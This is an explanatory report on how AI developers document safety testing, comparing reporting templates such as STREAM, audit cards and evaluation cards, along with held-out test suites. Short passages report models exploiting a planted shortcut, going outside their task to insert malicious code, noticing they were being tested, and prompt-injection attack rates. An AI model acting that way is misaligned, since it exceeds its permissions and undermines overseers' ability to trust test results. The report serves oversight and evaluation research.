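# Proposals for standardized, verifiable safety reporting by AI developers

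## What a safety report is, and what makes it comparable or checkable

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a document explaining how they tested it for danger, what they did to reduce the danger, and why they judged the release acceptable. Companies call this document a model card or a system card, and the term "model report" covers both. It differs from a safety framework, which is a company's standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from all of its models. Developers began publishing model reports voluntarily, but the European Union and some US states now require part of this reporting by law.

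Readers of a model report want to know whether the model is safer than its predecessor or a competitor's model. How well they can judge this depends on how comparable the results are. They also want to know whether the published figures are right. Confirming that depends on verifiability, the degree to which someone other than the developer can check the figures. A measure can improve comparability without improving verifiability, and vice versa.

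### What developers publish

Two reports from September 2026 give a fair idea of what safety reports look like. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as a web page two days later and revised it on three dates that month.

Much of each report consists of capability tests, which measure what a malicious user could do with the model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long tasks on designing the steps to acquire a dangerous virus. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 mark beyond which Anthropic treats a score as notable. Other tests measure safeguards. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks on Astra in which text from an untrusted source tries to hijack the model. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed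 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A third kind of test examines what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none.

Anthropic used these results to justify the release, but it applied no formula to them. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this view "with some uncertainty", and released the general-access configuration, Fable 5.1, with extra filters on biology.

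A few terms recur in all such documents. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, using a fixed procedure and scoring method. Its result depends on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, computing power and fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *Safety mitigations* are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from causing harm. A *checkpoint*, which Anthropic calls a snapshot, is a version of a model saved at some stage of its training. A *helpful-only version* is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers need it because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic found that several of its biological tests were prone to this error and took some of the scores from an earlier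 helpful-only checkpoint, which still refused occasionally.

Standardized reports on AI models predate the worry about AI-assisted weapons. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections, from intended use and evaluation data to ethical considerations and caveats. It focused mostly on uneven performance across groups of people, and its examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that prospective users would compare models by their cards. Two proposals from 2024 went further. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), modeled on social media companies' periodic transparency reports, proposed that every developer report on the same 100 indicators, chosen by outsiders rather than the companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier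 AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting mainly to governments. Developers would send details of training runs only to governments, but would send information on risks, incidents and mitigations to independent experts as well, and to other developers that shared information in return.

### Comparability

Two results are comparable if a difference between them reflects the models and not the way in which people tested them. Three conditions have to hold:

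1. *Same items and scoring.* Both models face the same questions or tasks, and the graders apply the same rule.
2. *Same test conditions.* The testers use equivalent elicitation and have the same filters and instructions switched on or off.
3. *Same kind of model version.* A released model stands against a released model, or a helpful-only version against a helpful-only version.

Comparing two companies requires the same conditions as comparing two years at one company, and neither comparison meets them.

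Scoring is hardest to keep consistent when people do it. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it equivalent to the previous model and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. With so few raters, scores could differ more between panels than between models.

Test conditions can matter as much as the model. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work, with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. OpenAI could truthfully have reported the improvement from Sol to Astra as either about 15 percentage points or 5. It published both sets of rates, but if another developer reports a single rate without saying what instructions the model had, readers can learn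 little from it.

The version of a model being tested can vary even within one report. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the tests of malicious agent use ran without the commercial product's extra safeguards, while the test of covert influence campaigns used a helpful-only variant. Both choices are defensible, because the worst a model could do is a different question from what an ordinary user will encounter. But comparing one company's helpful-only score with another's released-model score is misleading, because the gap reflects refusals as well as ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that testing only with safeguards in place makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them.

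Scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets keep changing, so scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with new ones. Developers also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models scored so near the top that the tests no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic plans to drop a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening because it doubts that the scores predict anything biological. These are good reasons, but each retirement still ends a series of scores. Developers usually deal with this by running the older model on the newer test, as OpenAI does in its tables, which gives a sound comparison between successive models. A trend over several years then has to be pieced together from such pairs, and OpenAI notes that the older model in a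 pair may be a later version than the one it launched.

### One virology test, several scores

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators, shows that a test's question format and scoring can hide an improvement between models. Its questions require the test-taker to work out why a practical laboratory experiment with viruses has gone wrong. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its model o3 used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct statement in a list. When SecureBio tested the same two models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out.

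In the single-answer format, a random guess has a one in *n* chance of picking the right answer from *n* options. In the multiple-response format, random guessing has only a one in 2ⁿ chance of correctly marking all *n* statements true or false, which is one in 16 for four statements and one in 1,024 for ten. Someone who can identify one correct answer but cannot judge all the other options gets full marks in the first format and none in the second. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. This is the most likely explanation, but the comparison is not a clean experiment because OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions.

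OpenAI disclosed the key detail, the single-answer format, in its report, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. Readers of the report could still come away believing that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

The o1 and o3 scores are long out of date as a guide to what models can do, and they measure knowledge, not safe conduct, but scores are still hard to compare. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic compared that with an expert average of 0.221, which comes from the multiple-response format. Comparing the 58% with o3's 59% would suggest that models had learned nothing in well over a year. Anthropic had also just updated its software for running the test. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 under the old implementation but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic does not consider these gaps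 meaningful, which seems right, so a gap of three or four points between two companies' scores on this test should not count for much either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score that excludes the 172 of 279 questions that require images, and it plainly warns against reading the result as a score on the full test.

If every developer filled in the same form, giving the name of the test, answer format, score and expert baseline, the entries for Beam and Mythos 5.1 would match line for line and both would be accurate. But nobody could use them to rank the two models, because one was tested on 107 questions and the other was tested on the images as well. Adding a line for the number of questions would usefully expose this mismatch but would not remove it, and McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Bommasani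 and colleagues describe an earlier case of this problem in social media companies' transparency reports, which share their main headings even though each company calculates its figures in its own way.

### Verifiability

A reported result can be checkable to different degrees. At the lowest level, the developer describes its method. Readers can then judge whether the test was sensible, and may notice a missing baseline or an odd choice of format, but they have to trust the developer about the number itself.

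Some details are too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish. For these, McCaslin and colleagues recommend *attestation*, in which the developer shows the withheld material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement that it has seen and checked the material. Attestation can establish, for instance, that the elicitation followed good practice, and it need not involve anyone looking at the model's answers.

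An outsider who obtains the logs, the stored record of the model's answers, can score them again. Re-scoring catches a faulty grader or an arithmetic error, but it cannot show that the logs are complete or that they came from the model named in the report. The outsider has to re-run the test to check that, which requires access to the right version of the model, the test items and the scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). McCaslin and colleagues observe that even a very detailed report may not be enough to re-run the test, because any of the three may be private.

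In September 2026, for example, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. A reader with only a description of the intended method could not have found the error. Re-scoring would have revealed it if the fault lay in the grading, but not if it lay in how the model ran. A correctly configured re-run could have exposed either fault, and many outsiders could have attempted one because HealthBench and Astra are both public. Outsiders often can't re-run tests for weapons knowledge, because the items are often secret and the version that matters is often a helpful-only one that the company does not release.

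Outside testing is not always verification in this sense. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, both examined Astra before release, but they ran their own tests instead of repeating OpenAI's. Such tests can find problems that the developer's missed. Astra never touched OpenAI's planted shortcut, but the UK institute saw it go outside the task in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises, in some cases by inserting malicious code into other people's software. The count fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. OpenAI's result and the institute's are compatible because the situations differed. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because Astra so often remarked in its reasoning that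 it was being tested.

A report can also be public without being verifiable. Social media companies published a great deal about their own conduct but rarely gave outsiders enough access to check it, which is why Bommasani and colleagues warn of transparency that is "performative and unverifiable".

A result can mislead even if it passes the most demanding check, the re-run. For example, a developer might try twenty combinations of prompt and checkpoint on a test of dangerous knowledge and get scores that follow a bell curve around 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of twenty such scores will on average be about 34%, a little under two standard deviations below the mean. If the developer publishes that score with its exact settings, an outsider can repeat the run and get 34% again, even though a typical combination scores about 40%. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence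 that companies have tested many variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks of general ability, and they think the same could happen with safety tests.

Which score is more honest to report depends on what the test measures. For a dangerous capability, it is the highest of the twenty scores, because the test is meant to show what the model can do at its best, and weak elicitation can only understate that. For a test of good behaviour, a high score flatters the model, so the worst runs deserve the attention. In both cases the reader needs to know how many runs there were, either from a full list or from a test plan that the developer fixed in advance. An outsider can confirm any single score on such a list far more easily than confirm that the list is complete.

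## Reporting templates and how published reports measure up

A reader who cannot re-run a test depends on what the developer chooses to report about it. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have drawn up lists of what developers and outside testers should disclose, and some of the researchers have compared published reports with their lists. The most detailed list is STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues. Its first version appeared in August 2025, after 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on it.

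### What STREAM requires

STREAM version 1 covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues started with chemistry and biology because companies seemed closer to agreeing on which capabilities would be dangerous in those fields than in many others. They left out red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

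All the information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives expert scores, a developer using the benchmark gets credit for them only if it restates them in the report. This helps readers, who would probably miss some of the evidence if they had to gather it from several documents.

The 28 criteria fall into six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer must disclose |
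|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability tested, and who might misuse it and how; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring rule; who wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For an automated grader: which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or another grader |
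| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested; which safety mitigations were active and any attempts to get round them; the prompting, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Summary figures such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | For a human baseline: who took part, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had. Without one: the reason, and some other point of comparison |
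| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what results would have overturned it; how the model might improve in the coming months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements among them |

A single test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. A developer describes either its human graders or its automated grader, and either a human baseline or the reason for not having one. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to one test, and only 19 apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline.

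Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. For elicitation, the developer must at least report how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether they gave it tools or fine-tuned it. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it designed the prompts, what limits it set on computing, and which sampling settings it used. A report earns one point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the further requirements, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing for less. According to McCaslin and colleagues, a report that earns less than a full point on any criterion does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinize the tests independently.

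Developers do not lose points for withholding dangerous details if they use attestation and the report confirms that the outside body received the withheld details. A developer might withhold the jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) that it used in testing. For the sample question, redacting the sensitive parts is enough. McCaslin and colleagues give a mock question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the steps of the answer redacted. A reader can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol, and a note gives its difficulty as the 54th percentile.

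### One result, before and after

Suppose a developer's report contains this passage, with invented figures:

> On our internal test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored 61%, below the expert score of 68%. We judge its biological risk to be low and are releasing it with our standard safeguards.

The passage would earn perhaps half a point each for the model's score, the experts' score, and the stated conclusion with its effect on the release. That makes 1.5 points out of 23. Rewritten to follow the template, it might read:

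> This test measures whether the model can help a person with an undergraduate science degree troubleshoot failed experiments while trying to produce a known virus. Before testing, we told an outside institute that a score under 45%, the average for such people, would be strong evidence that the model cannot give this help. A higher score would only mean that we should test further. A redacted question of average difficulty appears below. We drew 100 questions at random from a set of 160. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. A language model graded the short written answers, and its marks matched those of three virologists on 91% of a sample. We tested a near-final version that we had trained not to refuse. Without internet access, it averaged 61% over five runs (95% confidence interval 51–70%). With internet access, and taking the best of five answers, it scored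 74% (65–82%). Twelve virologists with doctorates, who had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI, averaged 68% (60–76%) on the same questions. We judge the risk to be low. Scores above the expert average on two of our three biological tests would have changed our conclusion. Two of the seven staff who reviewed the results over nine days thought that the 74% already justified a higher risk level.

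Both versions give the same 61%, but the conclusion looks much weaker in the second. The experts had internet access, while the model did not. When the model also had access and could keep its best answer of five, it scored six points above the experts. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the test cannot establish that the model is worse or better than an expert. Every score is also well above 45%, the threshold below which the developer had planned to rule out the danger.

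The rewritten passage would score highly under STREAM despite the poor judgement in it, because the criteria concern disclosure. The added detail also helps readers compare models. If a competitor reports 70% on the same test using all 160 questions and internet access, readers can see that the gap between 61% and 70% is weak evidence of a difference between the models. The detail improves verifiability much less. An outsider now knows what repeating the test would require, but without the questions and the near-final version still has to trust the 61% figure.

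### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports that predated the standard: OpenAI's on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). They chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to make a comparison worthwhile. The sample therefore represents the more open end of the industry, as some other developers had published no report on their main model.

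For most tests, two analysts worked independently. Each noted the passages that counted for or against each criterion and wrote down a reason for the grade. All three authors then met to settle differences, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. Reed and colleagues sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing the grades.

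This much procedure was necessary because the criteria leave room for judgement. McCaslin and colleagues had tried to reduce that room by having five people grade two reports with a draft of the standard, then clarifying the wording. Reed and colleagues still could not avoid some subjective judgement, and they think reasonable observers could disagree with some of their grades. All three of them had also helped to write STREAM, so the study does not show how consistently people new to the standard would apply it.

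The study counts 23 criteria, presumably because it treats the alternatives as one. At least one report met 16 of them at least partly for some test, and eight of those 16 fully. No report met the other seven. Individual reports did less well than this composite:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk |
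| Anthropic Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any one test |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any one test |

The gap between the composite and the individual reports suggests that much of the missing information was not hard to provide, since a competitor had provided it. For example, all three developers used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human baseline.

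Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from the published literature. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. But it would still have changed many readers' understanding of the report, and Google could have made it by looking up published figures.

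Three kinds of information stand out among those that nobody supplied.

- *Sample questions.* Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, and described it as covering specific steps in making a weapon. Without an example, a reader could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.
- *Full details of elicitation.* The reports gave some basic information, but not enough for a reader to judge whether better prompting or more computing would have raised the scores.
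- *Results that would have changed the conclusion.* Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but did not explain what combination of results would have led it to assign a higher risk level.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have omitted this information because they worried about helping attackers, letting test questions leak into training data, or giving away commercially valuable methods. These worries explain the missing elicitation details better than the missing sample questions, because a developer can redact a question, and publishing one item out of many contaminates very little of the test. Companies have a better excuse for not stating in advance what results would change their minds, since they weigh many kinds of evidence together and may not know beforehand how they will combine them. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results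 that the developer can revise.

The study covers three reports from one spring, and models and reports have changed a lot since. Even in 2025, its authors had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM has a good deal about the people who grade answers but little about the organisation that runs the test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a record of those circumstances, which could be a separate document or a section of a model report. Unlike STREAM version 1, it applies to every kind of evaluation. An audit card has six parts:

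1. *Who* carried out the evaluation, with their expertise and background.
2. *What* they evaluated and for what purpose, and whether they will repeat it.
3. *How* they did it.
4. *Access and resources*, including whether they could examine the model's internals or only send it questions, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time, computing and money they had.
5. *Integrity*, meaning who selected and paid the evaluators, and any conflicts of interest.
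6. *Review*, meaning who checked the work and how readers can report errors.

Throughout the card, the evaluators also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

The card's entries on access, integrity and review add the most to STREAM. For example, Apollo Research's statement that it had three days to test GPT-6 Astra would go under access and resources. A reader who knows this will treat a finding of little misbehaviour differently than if testing had lasted three months. The card also has a place for an "obsolescence criterion", a change after which the result no longer holds, such as substantial further fine-tuning. STREAM partly covers this by requiring a prediction of how much the model will improve after release.

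Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, produced by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations, 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and integrity averaged 0.15. Only seven reports gave any account of the evaluators' access or resources. Three covered how the organisation selected or contracted the people involved, but mostly for participants in human baselines rather than evaluators. None had an obsolescence criterion.

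Reporting also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 across all components. The scale is coarse, and a report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying why. But coarse scoring cannot explain why the averages for access and integrity were so low.

Governance frameworks did little to fill the gap at the time. Of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues examined, including laws, international statements and company policies, eight required or recommended disclosures about integrity, and only two about access and resources. The researchers also interviewed ten specialists and heard that policymakers had too little time and technical background to read evaluation reports closely, so the reports' main users were other evaluators.

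### Test settings across thousands of results

STREAM and audit cards both require someone to fill in a form. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) considered this a weakness, because forms duplicate work and rarely gain wide adoption. Their software instead assembles a record from public sources: databases of test runs, automatically written descriptions of benchmarks, and catalogues of models. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, maintains the project, which covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results by June 2026.

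Much of the work is establishing which results belong together. The software matches different names for the same model, then places each score in a hierarchy of five levels: the family of benchmarks, the composite index if there is one, the single benchmark, the part of that benchmark, and the scoring rule. For example, a reader can trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, as recorded by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another model's score on the whole of MATH would be a different measurement, even though both are labeled MATH.

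The software then computes four signals. It flags results that lack the settings needed to re-run the test, and measures how complete each benchmark's record is across 28 fields. It shows whether the developer or an outside party reported a result. It also flags results that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations. The software has two display modes, one for researchers and one for policymakers. A policymaker looking at a result with missing settings sees the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

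For ordinary tests, Reuel and colleagues checked only for the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of words. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, they also checked for the plan and limits of the evaluation. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path lacked at least one of the settings checked for. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and none of the agent tests included the plan or the limits.

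For 180 pairs of model and benchmark on which both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The zero may understate what developers disclosed, because the software draws on leaderboards, test logs and contributions from volunteers. If a developer gave the temperature in a long PDF and nobody entered it in a database, it could count as missing.

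The live version of the EvalEval Coalition's tool, *Evaluation Cards*, now has 134,652 score records, of which 78% lack at least one applicable setting, down from 96.5%. The coalition does not explain the drop. It may have added better-documented sources or changed how it counts, so the drop is not good evidence that anyone has started to disclose more. The 78% figure is also weak evidence about developers in particular, since 92% of the records come from third parties.

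A second finding from June 2026 is that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of the differences may be noise, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and two runs of the same model on a test of a hundred questions can differ by that much by chance. Even so, readers can't safely assume that a second measurement would confirm a score from a single source.

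The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Almost every record included the score, but the fields on the test's purpose, construction and limits were mostly empty. Evaluation Cards can reveal these gaps but cannot recover unpublished information.

### Guidance from government institutes

Government bodies have also begun to issue guidance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is intended for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. CAISI and a sister laboratory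 also produced a publication on statistics, introduced in NIST's *New Report*, which addresses unstated assumptions, confusion between different notions of performance, and misjudged uncertainty in benchmark reports.

CAISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network agreed on a preliminary list of practices in February 2026, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July, the network published fuller advice for outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). Its members recommend always scoring every model's answers in the same way. Whether the prompts and settings used to generate those answers should also be the same depends on the question. An evaluator who wants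 to know what each model can do at its best should adapt the prompt to the model, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.

This complicates the idea of equal test conditions, because two developers can both follow good practice and still use different prompts. Readers then need to know how hard each developer tried. The network recommends recording every revision to the test procedure, including what the evaluator changed, why, and how the results moved. A complete record would reveal if a developer had tried twenty combinations and published the most flattering one. However, the advice covers only automated tests, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. Current safety reports rely heavily on all of these.

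*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the same network by Canada's innovation department (ISED), takes a broader view. It asks evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It advises openness by default but distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full account of any weakness so they can fix it.

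ISED also explains why nearly every score needs a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. That is the range in which its score on other questions of the same kind could plausibly lie. A second model that gets 87 has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the result gives little reason to think it is better. To see how large a test would have to be, treat the two models' answers as independent. The standard error of the difference between the scores on *n* questions is then

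√[(0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) / *n*]

For *n* = 100, this standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the four-point gap. The gap reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only at about 610 questions. Fewer questions are often enough when both models answer the same ones, because the models tend to get the same ones wrong, but an evaluator needs the results for each question to calculate how many. Small differences between models would be much easier to judge if developers published these results, or shared them with an outside body, instead of publishing only an average and an interval.

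### Adoption and extension

Templates have so far had little visible effect on how developers lay out their reports. No developer appears to have described a 2026 model report as following STREAM, and Reuel and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most reporting formats remained "proposals on paper". Some of the recommended information still appears in reports that don't use the template. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, includes a threshold, the model version behind certain scores and a disagreement among expert graders. Outsiders cannot tell whether STREAM influenced any of this.

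STREAM also still seems to cover only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending it to cybersecurity and to models that improve AI would be fairly simple, but neither extension seems to have been published. They offered only preliminary advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who had run them. An uplift study is harder to report well because so much depends on the choice of task. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they substitute a harmless one, which may be easier or harder to work with. A study lasting a few days may miss what a novice could learn from a model over several months. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to explain how they chose the task, why they measured the outcome as they did, and whether they consulted experts.

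*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to a follow-up on this subject. It cites both STREAM and CONSORT, the established reporting guideline for clinical trials. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* addresses a different kind of risk and offers a common standard for reports on models that companies use in-house. The European Union's code of practice requires its own document, the Model Report.

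### Objections

The most obvious objection to a template is that it measures the quality of the report, not the test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if its tests and risk judgements are "highly flawed", and they warn against using STREAM to decide whether a model is safe. They argue that a complete report gives outsiders the means to find the flaws. In the imagined virology result, an attentive reader could see from the report alone that the experts could use the internet and the model could not.

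This defence is sound only if readers know the subject and have the time. A journalist or legislator who learns that a report scored 22 out of 23 may well mistake that for a safety rating. Reuel and colleagues left letter grades, pass marks and completeness rankings out of Evaluation Cards, which show only what is missing. That design is probably safer for a general audience. STREAM's points are more useful to a company's own staff, who can see which half-points their report lacks.

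Another worry is that developers will fill in templates without disclosing anything useful. ISED expects report templates to spread, and points to one from CAISI, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back innovation. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make empty answers harder to give. They dropped vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developer built the test, and asked instead about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independent had checked the answers. They acknowledge, however, that some disclosures are required only when there is something to report, such as a major limitation of the test or a problem during the human baseline. An outsider often cannot tell whether there was, so a developer that leaves out such a problem may lose no points.

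A related concern is the work involved, since safety teams often test under severe time pressure before a release. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria need only a few sentences, that they supply a three-page template, and that a developer running a rigorous test should already have most of the information. This is persuasive for the number of questions or the model version, but less so for a human baseline, which takes time and money to obtain. A developer without a baseline can still earn full credit by explaining why it has none and offering another comparison. Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting can take time away from the evaluation itself, particularly at small organisations.

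Disclosure could also help people who want to cause harm. A developer that published its jailbreaks would be giving them instructions, and even a test question might point to an important step in making a weapon. STREAM deals with this through redaction and attestation, and ISED through its separate audiences. Both need a body that is competent to judge the withheld material and willing to sign a statement about it, and both rely on developers to withhold only what is dangerous. Reed and colleagues would let companies keep commercially valuable elicitation methods private on similar terms, which is reasonable but considerably widens what can be withheld. Much of what determines a score may then be known only to the developer and a single outside institute.

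None of these safeguards proves that the developer filled in the form truthfully. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of audit cards, but reply that other fields also face fraud and deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Specific written claims are at least easier to test. An investigator can check almost nothing in a statement like "the model scored below experts", but if a developer reports five runs on a named version with 100 questions, someone with access to the logs can check whether that is true.

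## Shared test suites whose items are kept secret

A template can show readers that two developers used different tests, but it cannot make the tests the same. The direct remedy is to give both models the same questions and keep the questions secret from both developers. A *held-out suite* is a set of test items that developers cannot see and therefore cannot train their models on. The suite is shared when one body runs it on several developers' models using the same procedure.

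Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which may include published tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into the training data of about half of 31 models. A model trained on a test's questions can score higher on it without being more capable or safer.

### How a shared suite works

1. *Writing.* Experts or contractors write many more items than one round needs. The body in charge divides them at random into a public sample, a secret suite and a reserve. Because the division is random, the public sample is a fair guide to the secret items.
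2. *Custody.* A body independent of the developers stores the items, answers and scoring rules, and records who has seen them.
3. *Running.* That body puts the items to each model and fixes the version and settings. Depending on the purpose, it tests either the released product with its normal safeguards or a helpful-only version, if the developer will supply one.
4. *Grading.* One scoring rule applies to every answer. A language model usually does most of the grading, and people check a sample.
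5. *Publication.* The body publishes the failure rate, its margin of error, the number of items, and the versions of the model and the suite. It does not publish the items.
6. *Retirement.* The body replaces items that have leaked or become too easy. It can then publish the old ones, unless they are dangerous in themselves.

Items become too easy sooner than expected, and once several models fail none of them, the suite can no longer rank those models. A model that fails none of 500 items could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

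### Linking an old suite to a new one

As with developers' own tests, running an older model on the new items keeps scores comparable from one version of the suite to the next. Suppose model B fails 8% of a 500-item suite in year one. In year two the body writes 500 harder items, and model C fails 12% of them. C looks worse than B, but the body has to run B on the harder items too before it can compare them.

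| | Year-one suite | Year-two suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 40 of 500 failed (8%) | 90 of 500 failed (18%) |
| Model C | not run | 60 of 500 failed (12%) |

C is safer than B on this measure, although its published figure is worse. Only the figures in the right-hand column can be soundly compared, and there C fails six percentage points less often. The standard error of that difference, using the earlier formula for comparing scores of 83% and 87%, is about 2.25 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 2 to 10 points, so C's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

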